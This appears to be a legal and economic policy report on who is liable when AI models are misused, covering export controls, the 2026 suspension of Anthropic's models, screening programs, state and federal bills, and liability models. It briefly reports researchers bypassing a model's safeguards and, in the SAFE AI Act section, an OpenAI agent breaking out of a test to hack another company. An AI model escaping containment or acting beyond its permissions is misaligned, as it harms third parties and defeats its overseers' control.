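Avoiding knowledge does not always protect a company either. Ochoa cites a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech*, in which the Court treated willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A company is willfully blind if it believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A developer that switched off its fraud detector because it kept flagging a large customer might meet this test, but one that never built a detector out of carelessness would not.

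A shield modeled on the gun statute would have the same weakness. Its exception for knowing violations would be useful only if a law required developers to test their models or install safeguards. If the law only punished developers for knowingly releasing a dangerous model, a developer could avoid liability by not finding out whether its model was dangerous.

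## Export controls: screening buyers and uses before release

Under the Supreme Court's intent test, a seller is less likely to be liable if it never learns what its customers are planning. American export law gives sellers of dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and seriously harmful uses, more reason to find out, because it requires them to consider the buyer and the purpose before shipping. Since 2025 the US government has tried twice to apply this law to AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have set up their own similar screening programs.

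### One sale, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive items and require licenses to export them, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed regulations.

One listed item is the triggered spark gap, a switch that releases a powerful, precisely timed electrical pulse. Hospitals use spark gaps in machines that break up kidney stones, and a bomb maker can use them to detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 of them from an American supplier and said they were for a hospital in Soweto.

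The supplier had to check the destination because the list includes spark gaps, which could go to South Africa without a license but not to Pakistan. It also had to check the end user, because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license even for many goods that other buyers can get without one. The last check, on end use, also applies to unlisted goods. Under the nuclear rule, which Chan Robles' *Title 15* reproduces, a seller needs a license to send any item covered by the regulations to most countries if it knows the item will be used in certain nuclear work.

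Karni's order passed every check on paper, but the quantity was suspicious because a hospital needs only a few spark gaps. BIS publishes a list of such warning signs, or "red flags". They include a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as several sophisticated lasers for a small bakery, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. A seller may take the customer's word unless it sees a red flag, in which case it must ask questions. If the answers do not explain the red flag, the seller should cancel the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a license application.

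Karni was really buying for a customer in Pakistan. An informant tipped off American agents, who had the manufacturer disable the parts before shipping them. A judge later sentenced Karni to three years in prison.

### What counts as knowledge

The end-use rules depend on what the seller "knows", which export law defines broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" (quoted from the regulations by GW Thompson Law). Under BIS's definition, officials can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them.

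BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from saying what they will do with a product. Doing so gives no protection and usually counts against the company when BIS decides on a penalty. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company. In a case described by GW Thompson Law, BIS concluded that a camera seller, Unisol, knew its sale was illegal because another company had notified it. The law firm doubts that this was fair, since Unisol may never have read the message. Under this approach, a chatbot company that left automated warnings unread, as Jonathan Gavalas's father says Google did, would probably be treated as knowing what they said.

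BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to base the knowledge test on what a reasonable person would know and to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not". These changes would have brought the test close to negligence, and BIS paired them with a safe harbor for exporters. The current definition includes neither change.

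What the seller knows matters less when an item already needs a license. If the seller ships it without one, BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, and a federal appeals court upheld that power in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the money goes to the government rather than to victims. But a criminal conviction requires proof that the seller acted willfully, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog.

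Export law therefore applies strict liability to a short list of dangerous items and a knowledge test to everything else. Under both rules, the seller has to classify the product and review the order before the sale, while it can still refuse.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, BIS added AI models to its export control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. American companies and those from certain allied countries could still send weights to most places without applying for a license, but not to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad.

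The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the limit would therefore rise over time. If someone published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would become exempt.

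The exemption was sensible in one way, because keeping a model secret achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But oddly, it would also have let a company post its weights online for the whole world without the license it needed to send them to a single Chinese laboratory.

The rule would also have done little to stop malicious users, because it controlled copies of the model, and a thief who asks a hosted model to write a hacking program never receives a copy. The rule's main value would have been to keep foreign governments and rival companies from getting the model itself.

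Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them and called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS rescinded it on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this also removed the list entry for model weights.

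The replacement rule controls computing power. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to sell advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers must investigate who owns their customers, though the rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Chip sellers and data centers now do the screening, mainly by checking where a customer has its headquarters. American law again has no standing export rule for the models themselves.

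### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can still restrict an individual company by notifying it in an "is-informed" letter that a particular export now needs a license. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either of the company's two newest models. Claude Mythos 5 had advanced hacking skills, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. Claude Fable 5, released to the public that week, was essentially the same model with safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law has long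 treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It added that no developer could guarantee perfect resistance to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

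The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. It did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

Loveless, an export lawyer, gives the best defense of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export law has always covered software and technology, and if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous skills, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the details afterward. But nationality is a poor guide to intent. The order treated an Anthropic engineer with a foreign passport as a risk, while an American criminal would have needed no license. If similar orders follow, Greenberg Traurig expects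 developers to consider how to establish users' nationality, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Honest people would then have to show a passport to use a chatbot, and criminals from permitted countries would still have access.

The threat of losing a whole product overnight is a strong reason to test safeguards thoroughly. Anthropic had already done so, and reports thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards, some by the American and British governments. Developers can work toward a published standard, but the June letter did not explain the government's concern. Ten days before the letter, President Trump ordered a framework for federal experts to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Participation is voluntary.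 A required review with stated criteria would give developers a much clearer target and raise any dispute before customers depended on the model.

### Private screening

Companies have built their own versions of the end-user check, mostly for computer security, where security testers and thieves use the same skills.

| Program | Who gets access | What it unlocks | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
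| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | People who verify their identity and teams whose employers apply | Security work that OpenAI's automated checks might otherwise block | Handing over identification, or weaker help without it |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Selected companies and groups that maintain critical software | An early version of Mythos | Everyone else has to wait |
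| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The public | Most of Mythos's abilities, apart from help on some dangerous topics | Some legitimate requests get a weaker model, and Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days |

Project Glasswing began because the model had become very good at finding software flaws. According to the announcement Ramakrishnan quotes, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and to the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. The owner of the cold-storage warehouse would benefit only if the company that wrote the door software, or one of its suppliers, was chosen. Small firms with old software are probably the last to get help, though they may be the easiest targets for a burglar.

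OpenAI's program is open to individuals, including self-employed testers. A verified tester could still attack a warehouse whose owner never hired him, but the identity check makes him easier to find afterward and makes a ban more effective. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI closed her first. That would be harder if each account required a different identity document, though someone could still steal or borrow one.

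Screening can also wrongly block people with legitimate work. A tester may have no employer to vouch for her, or may live in a country whose documents the system does not accept. Researchers who study government spyware may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Each error usually does limited harm because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. The weaker model may well find the flaw in the warehouse doors. A refusal would do more harm to a hospital under cyberattack at three in the morning, so such organizations are better off getting verified in advance.

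These programs differ from export law in who bears the consequences of a mistake. An exporter that ships a listed item without the required license pays a penalty, but if OpenAI verifies a thief, it owes nothing unless the victim wins one of the difficult claims described in earlier sections. A rejected user cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

Screening also gives a victim's lawyer more evidence of what the developer knew. Courts could reduce this problem by borrowing BIS's approach in deciding what reasonable care requires. A developer would not have to investigate every customer, but it would have to follow up on red flags, and deliberately avoiding them would not excuse it. A request for working break-in programs for a dozen warehouses in the same city would be a red flag if it came from an account registered to a florist. One request to find weak points in a door system would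 not be, since testers send such requests every day.

### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

All of these checks depend on the seller being able to refuse a buyer. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because it never learns who downloaded the model, so it has to rely on precautions before release, such as removing harmful material from the training data. European law gives some open-weight developers lighter duties, and responsibility for modified copies was a major point of dispute in the debate over California's SB 1047.

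Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after taking out material about cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot made the weights public on November 4.

The removal about doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it took back only 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model had gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth. A thief with a tool that works four times out of five can move on to another warehouse when it fails. The average score also does not show which tasks the model lost. If they were the hardest and most damaging attacks, Moonshot achieved more than the 9.5-point drop indicates.

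Removing training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs particular facts that a developer can leave out. Breaking into software takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing it, so Moonshot could not have removed much more without making the model a worse programmer.

Honest security testers lose the same 9.5 points, and they cannot regain them by verifying their identity, as they could with OpenAI. Screening lets a developer keep a dangerous capability in its model and limit who can use it, whereas an open-weight developer has to make one decision for all users.

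### Is control futile?

Critics can fairly question what American companies achieve by checking users' nationality if anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic made a similar argument against the June order, saying that other models could find the same flaws. Export officials faced this problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption while foreign companies sold it freely. The government dropped most of those limits in 2000.

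The argument holds only for skills that are already widely available, as does the moral defense that users could get the same help elsewhere. The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and Project Glasswing's partners could use such a gap to repair their software. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months, but it still postpones the danger.

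The 2025 rule's moving limit was therefore a good idea, even if training operations are a crude measure of what a model can do. Developers could apply the same principle by regularly testing the best open models and relaxing their own checks on skills those models already offer. But the least careful open-weight developer would then set the standard for everyone. American export law has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its own model, so only an agreement between governments could solve that problem.

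### Is code speech?

Encryption also produced the main free-speech objection to export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program and explain it to other mathematicians, but the government said he needed an export license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another federal appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

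Code can be protected speech and still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and that people cannot read as an explanation of anything, although publishing them does help other researchers. The First Amendment objection also doesn't apply to private screening, because the amendment limits the government and not companies like OpenAI.

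The First Amendment argument has more force against the June order, which cut people off from a model's answers. As in *Garcia*, a company could rely on its users' right to receive information. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that judges would readily reject the government's defense, since they tend to defer to the government on national security.

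The Ninth Circuit's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Anthropic objected to the June order on similar grounds, although it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A statute with published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right to go to court would largely address both complaints.

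## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The order that shut down Fable 5 gave developers no published standard to meet. Two years earlier, California's legislature had tried to write one. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have written negligence law's ordinary duty of care into a statute for developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and most of the laws that followed regulate those developers without imposing that duty.

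### The duty in SB 1047

According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill covered only models whose training used at least $100 million worth of computing. The bill required developers of these models to write a safety and security protocol before training, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down every copy under their control.

Choi quotes SB 1047's central duty, to take reasonable care not to produce a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". A separate clause would have prohibited developers from releasing a model while such a risk remained. Because "enabling" covered what users did with the model, a criminal's free choice would not by itself have excused the developer.

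Under SB 1047, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The burglary at the cold-storage warehouse would have fallen far short of this threshold, but a gang that used the same program to thaw the stock of most of California's food warehouses might have reached it.

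SB 1047 would not have held developers responsible for harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", in the wording quoted in *My takes on SB 1047*. This exclusion is a narrow version of the defense that users could get the same help elsewhere. A developer could not have used the exclusion if its model explained a step that only a trained chemist could have found in the scientific literature.

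The duty would also have applied to "covered model derivatives," which included exact copies, copies with further training and copies combined with other software. If a stranger downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and gave it to terrorists, the state could have asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent that. Responsibility would have moved to the person who made the changes only if the further training cost more than $10 million and took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing safeguards costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible in nearly every case that matters for misuse.

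Only the attorney general could have enforced the duty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Anthropic requested an amendment that let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. Earlier versions would have let the state sue a developer for careless safety practices before anyone was hurt. The amendment made the bill less intrusive but also closer to ordinary negligence law, which already deals with carelessness after the harm.

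### The veto, and whether to regulate models or uses

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and so would impose strict standards on even a large model's basic functions. He also warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous and would not be covered. Addressing both objections would mean covering more models but regulating fewer of their uses.

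Andrew Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker cannot design it to work only in the first two. He concluded that safety is a property of applications rather than of the technology inside them, so legislators should regulate applications and attach liability to them.

The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that it covered only the handful of companies developing extremely powerful models, and only very serious harms. Brookings adds that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, so the bill mainly clarified what that duty requires. If so, it would have created less new liability than its opponents feared. The bill's main additions were the written protocol, the audits and a state official with the power to enforce them.

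Ng's approach works well when the danger comes from what a deployer does. A legislature can regulate hiring tools, for example, because software companies sell them openly. In September 2026 California regulated companion chatbots in this way with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child safety audits, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

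Regulating applications rather than models works badly for deliberate misuse. Poisoning is already illegal, and nobody sells a poisoning application that a regulator could inspect. The poisoner uses the same chatbot as everyone else, so only the developer and the deployer can add safeguards. The comparison to a motor is also weak, because a chatbot can explain to a user how to build a bomb. But Newsom and Ng had a point that the cost of training a model is a poor measure of its danger.

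### Published plans instead of a duty

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which contains no general duty of reasonable care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on liability.

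Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The property damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047.

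Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It now requires developers to publish plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

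Both laws require developers to explain how they handle risk, but neither sets a limit on acceptable risk. The European Code of Practice requires more, because developers that sign it must keep to the limits they set for themselves.

### How a published plan could decide a lawsuit

An injured person cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but can still sue for negligence and use the developer's plan as evidence. For example, a developer might promise in its plan that outside testers will try to make each new model attack critical infrastructure, then skip the test to meet a deadline. If a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient in surgery is harmed, the patient's family could cite the plan but would still have to prove that skipping the test was careless.

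The family could show the jury the developer's own plan. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a suit over a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court let the jury consider the police department's rules for driving in an emergency. Such rules don't settle what reasonable care requires, because a company may promise more than the law demands. But a developer that had publicly promised to run a test would find it hard to call that test unreasonable.

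The family could also compare the plan with those of other developers. Before these laws, an outsider might have struggled to learn which precautions were usual. If four competitors publish plans that include the test, skipping the test looks careless even if the defendant never promised to run it. The comparison matters most if courts judge developers by the customs of their profession, as Choi suggests.

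A plaintiff may have an easier way to prove unreasonable conduct. Choi notes that violating a safety statute can itself be proof, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own plan. Courts generally allow this only when the statute was meant to prevent the type of harm that happened. The developer would argue that SB 53 is about catastrophes, and that one death in one hospital is not a catastrophe as the law defines it. That argument would be even stronger against a claim by the owner of the burgled warehouse.

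Following the plan would help the developer's defense, but a jury could still decide the plan itself was too weak. Detailed promises can reassure customers and regulators, but they also create evidence for plaintiffs, so developers have a reason to write vague plans that are almost impossible to break. The main check on vagueness is comparison with more specific plans, which works only if some developers keep publishing them.

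Fathom, an organization that promotes independent bodies for verifying AI safety, objects to leaving such judgments to juries at all, because jurors are not experts and may have to decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier. By then the field will have changed so much that developers will learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to set standards of care and update them constantly. It also accepts that injured people need a chance to have their claims heard in court, which is hard to reconcile with expert standards if meeting the standard ends the case.

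### The defense that the AI did it

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". If an AI agent left to manage a company's network deletes a customer's files, neither the agent's developer nor the company can avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

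Choi thought this argument was weak even without a statute. A developer that cannot predict its model's behavior is still responsible for releasing it without proper controls, as long as the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. AB 316 therefore mostly saves claimants from having to rebut the argument.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise other defenses, arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was at fault. The maker of the coding assistant could still blame the thief, because a person, not the AI, decided to steal. The law therefore helps victims of AI agents that cause harm on their own much more than victims of malicious users.

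### Immunity in exchange for safety measures

Other legislators have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, certification or testing. Whether this protection leads developers to spend more on safety depends on how demanding the conditions are, and the three main proposals differ widely.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. The bill covers AI products used by doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer would have to publish information including its evaluation methods, the product's known failures and the instructions that shape its behavior. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or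 acted recklessly would lose the immunity the bill offers.

A doctor who relied on bad advice from the product would remain liable to the patient, but the patient could go uncompensated if the product was at fault and the doctor had been reasonably careful. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill put most of the risk on professionals and asked developers only for transparency. The bill has little to do with malicious users, because the text on congress.wiki preserves claims over conduct outside professional use. The Senate has not voted on it.

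Under the version of California's SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed in 2025, approved private organizations would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom supported the idea. Its weakness was that developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, so a certifier could have won customers by being lenient.

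Newsom signed a version in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Accounts of the signed law describe no defense against lawsuits, so the shield probably did not survive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

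Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, bears most directly on malicious users. It would make a developer immune from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and reports on its models. These harms start at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, and they include a criminal's use of a model to make a biological weapon.

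The Illinois General Assembly's text offers two easier ways to comply. A developer with a suitable protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the European Code of Practice or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The first option would give the Code more legal weight than it has under European law.

The conditions would do some good, since testing by a federal agency could find dangers that a company missed. But the immunity applies only when the harm is enormous, so the warehouse owner could still sue a careless developer over a vanload of stock, while the families of 100 people killed in a poison gas attack could not. The legislature does not appear to have passed the bill.

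### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on what must happen before a model is released and on who is responsible for harm to third parties.

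| Proposal | Before release | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluation through independent verification organizations, with no binding federal safety standards | Apparently left to existing law, though Trahan has a separate liability bill |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval, with testing by independent verification organizations | Apparently left to existing law |
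| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Testing by government evaluators inside the company, against federal standards | The developer answers for unintended actions its model takes against them |

The FRONTIER Act is based partly on SB 53. The original text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses many of the same definitions, but it counts any theft of a model's weights as a safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

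The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability rule of the three, but its wording may not help the victims of malicious users. If an agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's did, its action is plainly unintended. But when the coding assistant writes a working program for a thief, it does what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whether the developer's intentions count instead. The AI LEAD Act would be clearer here because it has an express rule on foreseeable misuse. The SAFE AI Act would do more to protect the warehouse owner before release, if the government's safety standards covered burglary tools.

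Under the MONITOR Act, a developer with government approval would have a good argument in court that it had been careful. Courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof of it, unless the statute makes compliance a complete defense. Congress should say whether it intends approval to be evidence or a complete defense. Otherwise, the licensing system could end up giving developers the protection of the Illinois bill without any public debate.

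SB 1047's duty may also return at the federal level. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The June order against Anthropic did not provide for such a challenge.

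Unlike the three bills in the table, the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That wording would put SB 53 and the RAISE Act at risk but probably wouldn't affect ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. A broader override could also block lawsuits under state law, which would leave victims worse off unless Congress let them sue under federal law instead.

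Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of all these bills will have to introduce them again.

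## Which allocation rewards safety work before release: the economic models

Most of the statutes and bills in the last section require developers to write plans, run tests or get approval. Negligence and strict liability instead threaten them with damages after harm occurs, and economists have long studied how that threat changes what a company spends on safety beforehand. They model a company as caring only about its own profit. Many developers care about more than that, but a rule that makes even a selfish company careful should work on them too.

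### The Hand rule

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had gone ashore the day before, leaving nobody aboard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that an unattended barge would break loose (P) multiplied by the resulting damage (L). Under the Hand rule, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, or B < P × L.

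Suppose keeping a man aboard cost $10 a day, and an unattended barge had one chance in 1,000 each day of causing $25,000 of damage. The expected damage would be $25 a day, so the owner would be careless to save the $10. The rule applies to one precaution at a time. If a second man would prevent only another $3 of expected damage a day, the owner need not hire him. Some accidents will therefore happen without anyone being careless.

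Jurors rarely hear the formula. Under the standard California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Economists use the formula because it shows what a well-informed jury would be trying to work out.

### One developer under different rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding model. Without safeguards, criminals will use it to do $50 million in damage. Safeguards costing $8 million would cut the damage to $10 million.

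The model also has a dual-use feature that finds weak points in software. It is worth 30 to society because companies use it to repair their programs before thieves attack them. The developer earns only 6 of the 30 as profit. The rest goes to customers who would have paid more than they were charged, and to people like the warehouse owner, who benefits from safer door software without buying the model. Removing the feature would prevent 8 of the damage, with or without safeguards. If the developer had already installed the safeguards, removing the feature would cut the remaining damage from 10 to 2.

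Society does best if the developer adds the safeguards and keeps the feature, which gives a net gain of 12 (30 − 8 − 10). The developer's choice depends on who pays for the damage.

If the developer faces no liability, it skips the safeguards, because they cost 8 and earn it nothing. It keeps the feature and makes 6, while criminals cause 50 in damage.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the damage. The safeguards now cost it 8 and save it 40, so it adds them. But the feature earns it only 6 and adds 8 to the damages it owes, so it drops the feature. Society loses a feature worth 30 and avoids only 8 in damage.

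Under negligence, a court that applies the Hand rule correctly will require the safeguards, which cost 8 and prevent 40 in harm, but not the removal of the feature, which would sacrifice 30 to prevent 8. A developer that adds the safeguards therefore owes nothing for the remaining 10 and keeps its 6. If it skipped them, it would owe the full 50, because the safeguards would have prevented four-fifths of the harm and each victim could argue that they would probably have been spared.

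Suppose a legislature offers a conditional shield that gives immunity to any developer that publishes a safety plan. The plan costs 1. The developer publishes it, skips the safeguards and makes 5. If the shield instead requires installing the safeguards, the result is the same as under negligence, except that the developer also knows in advance what it has to do. If the shield also requires removing the feature, a developer that would otherwise face only negligence claims will turn it down.

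| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Skips the safeguards, keeps the feature | Gains 6 | Loses 20 |
| Strict liability | Adds the safeguards, drops the feature | Loses 10 | Loses 10 |
| Negligence | Adds the safeguards, keeps the feature | Loses 2 | Gains 12 |
| Shield for publishing a plan | Skips the safeguards, keeps the feature | Gains 5 | Loses 21 |
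| Shield for installing the safeguards | Adds the safeguards, keeps the feature | Loses 2 | Gains 12 |

The table leaves out the rest of the model's profits and benefits, which are the same in every row.

Negligence does well here partly because the court knows all the numbers. Jurors who counted only the developer's profit from the feature would compare 6 with 8 and find the developer careless for keeping it. Negligence also leaves innocent victims to bear the remaining 10, while strict liability would not.

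The ranking can change when carelessness is hard to prove. Suppose only one victim in ten can prove it, but half can prove that the model helped the criminal. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay 5 in damages if it skips the safeguards, which is less than the 8 they cost, so it skips them. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 25 if it skips them and 13 if it adds them (8 for the safeguards and 5 in damages), so it adds them. It also keeps the feature, which now adds only 4 to its damages and still earns 6. Strict liability produces the best outcome here, and negligence works no better than no liability.

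### Users who cannot pay

When only the user is liable, the maker's incentive to add safety features depends on whether the user can pay for the harm. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005) found that making buyers alone responsible for injuring other people is the most efficient rule if the buyers have enough money to pay for the harm they do. Suppose a safety guard on a power tool costs $20 and prevents an expected $50 of injury to bystanders. A buyer who would have to compensate the bystanders will pay $20 more for the guard, so the maker has a reason to fit it.

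Many people who injure others are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what a court would award. A buyer with no savings will not pay extra for the guard, since he would never pay the $50 either. The maker leaves it off and sells too many tools, because the price does not reflect the harm they do. For such buyers, Hay and Spier recommend that the maker pay whatever part of the damages the buyer cannot. The buyer still risks losing everything he owns, and the maker has a reason to fit the guard.

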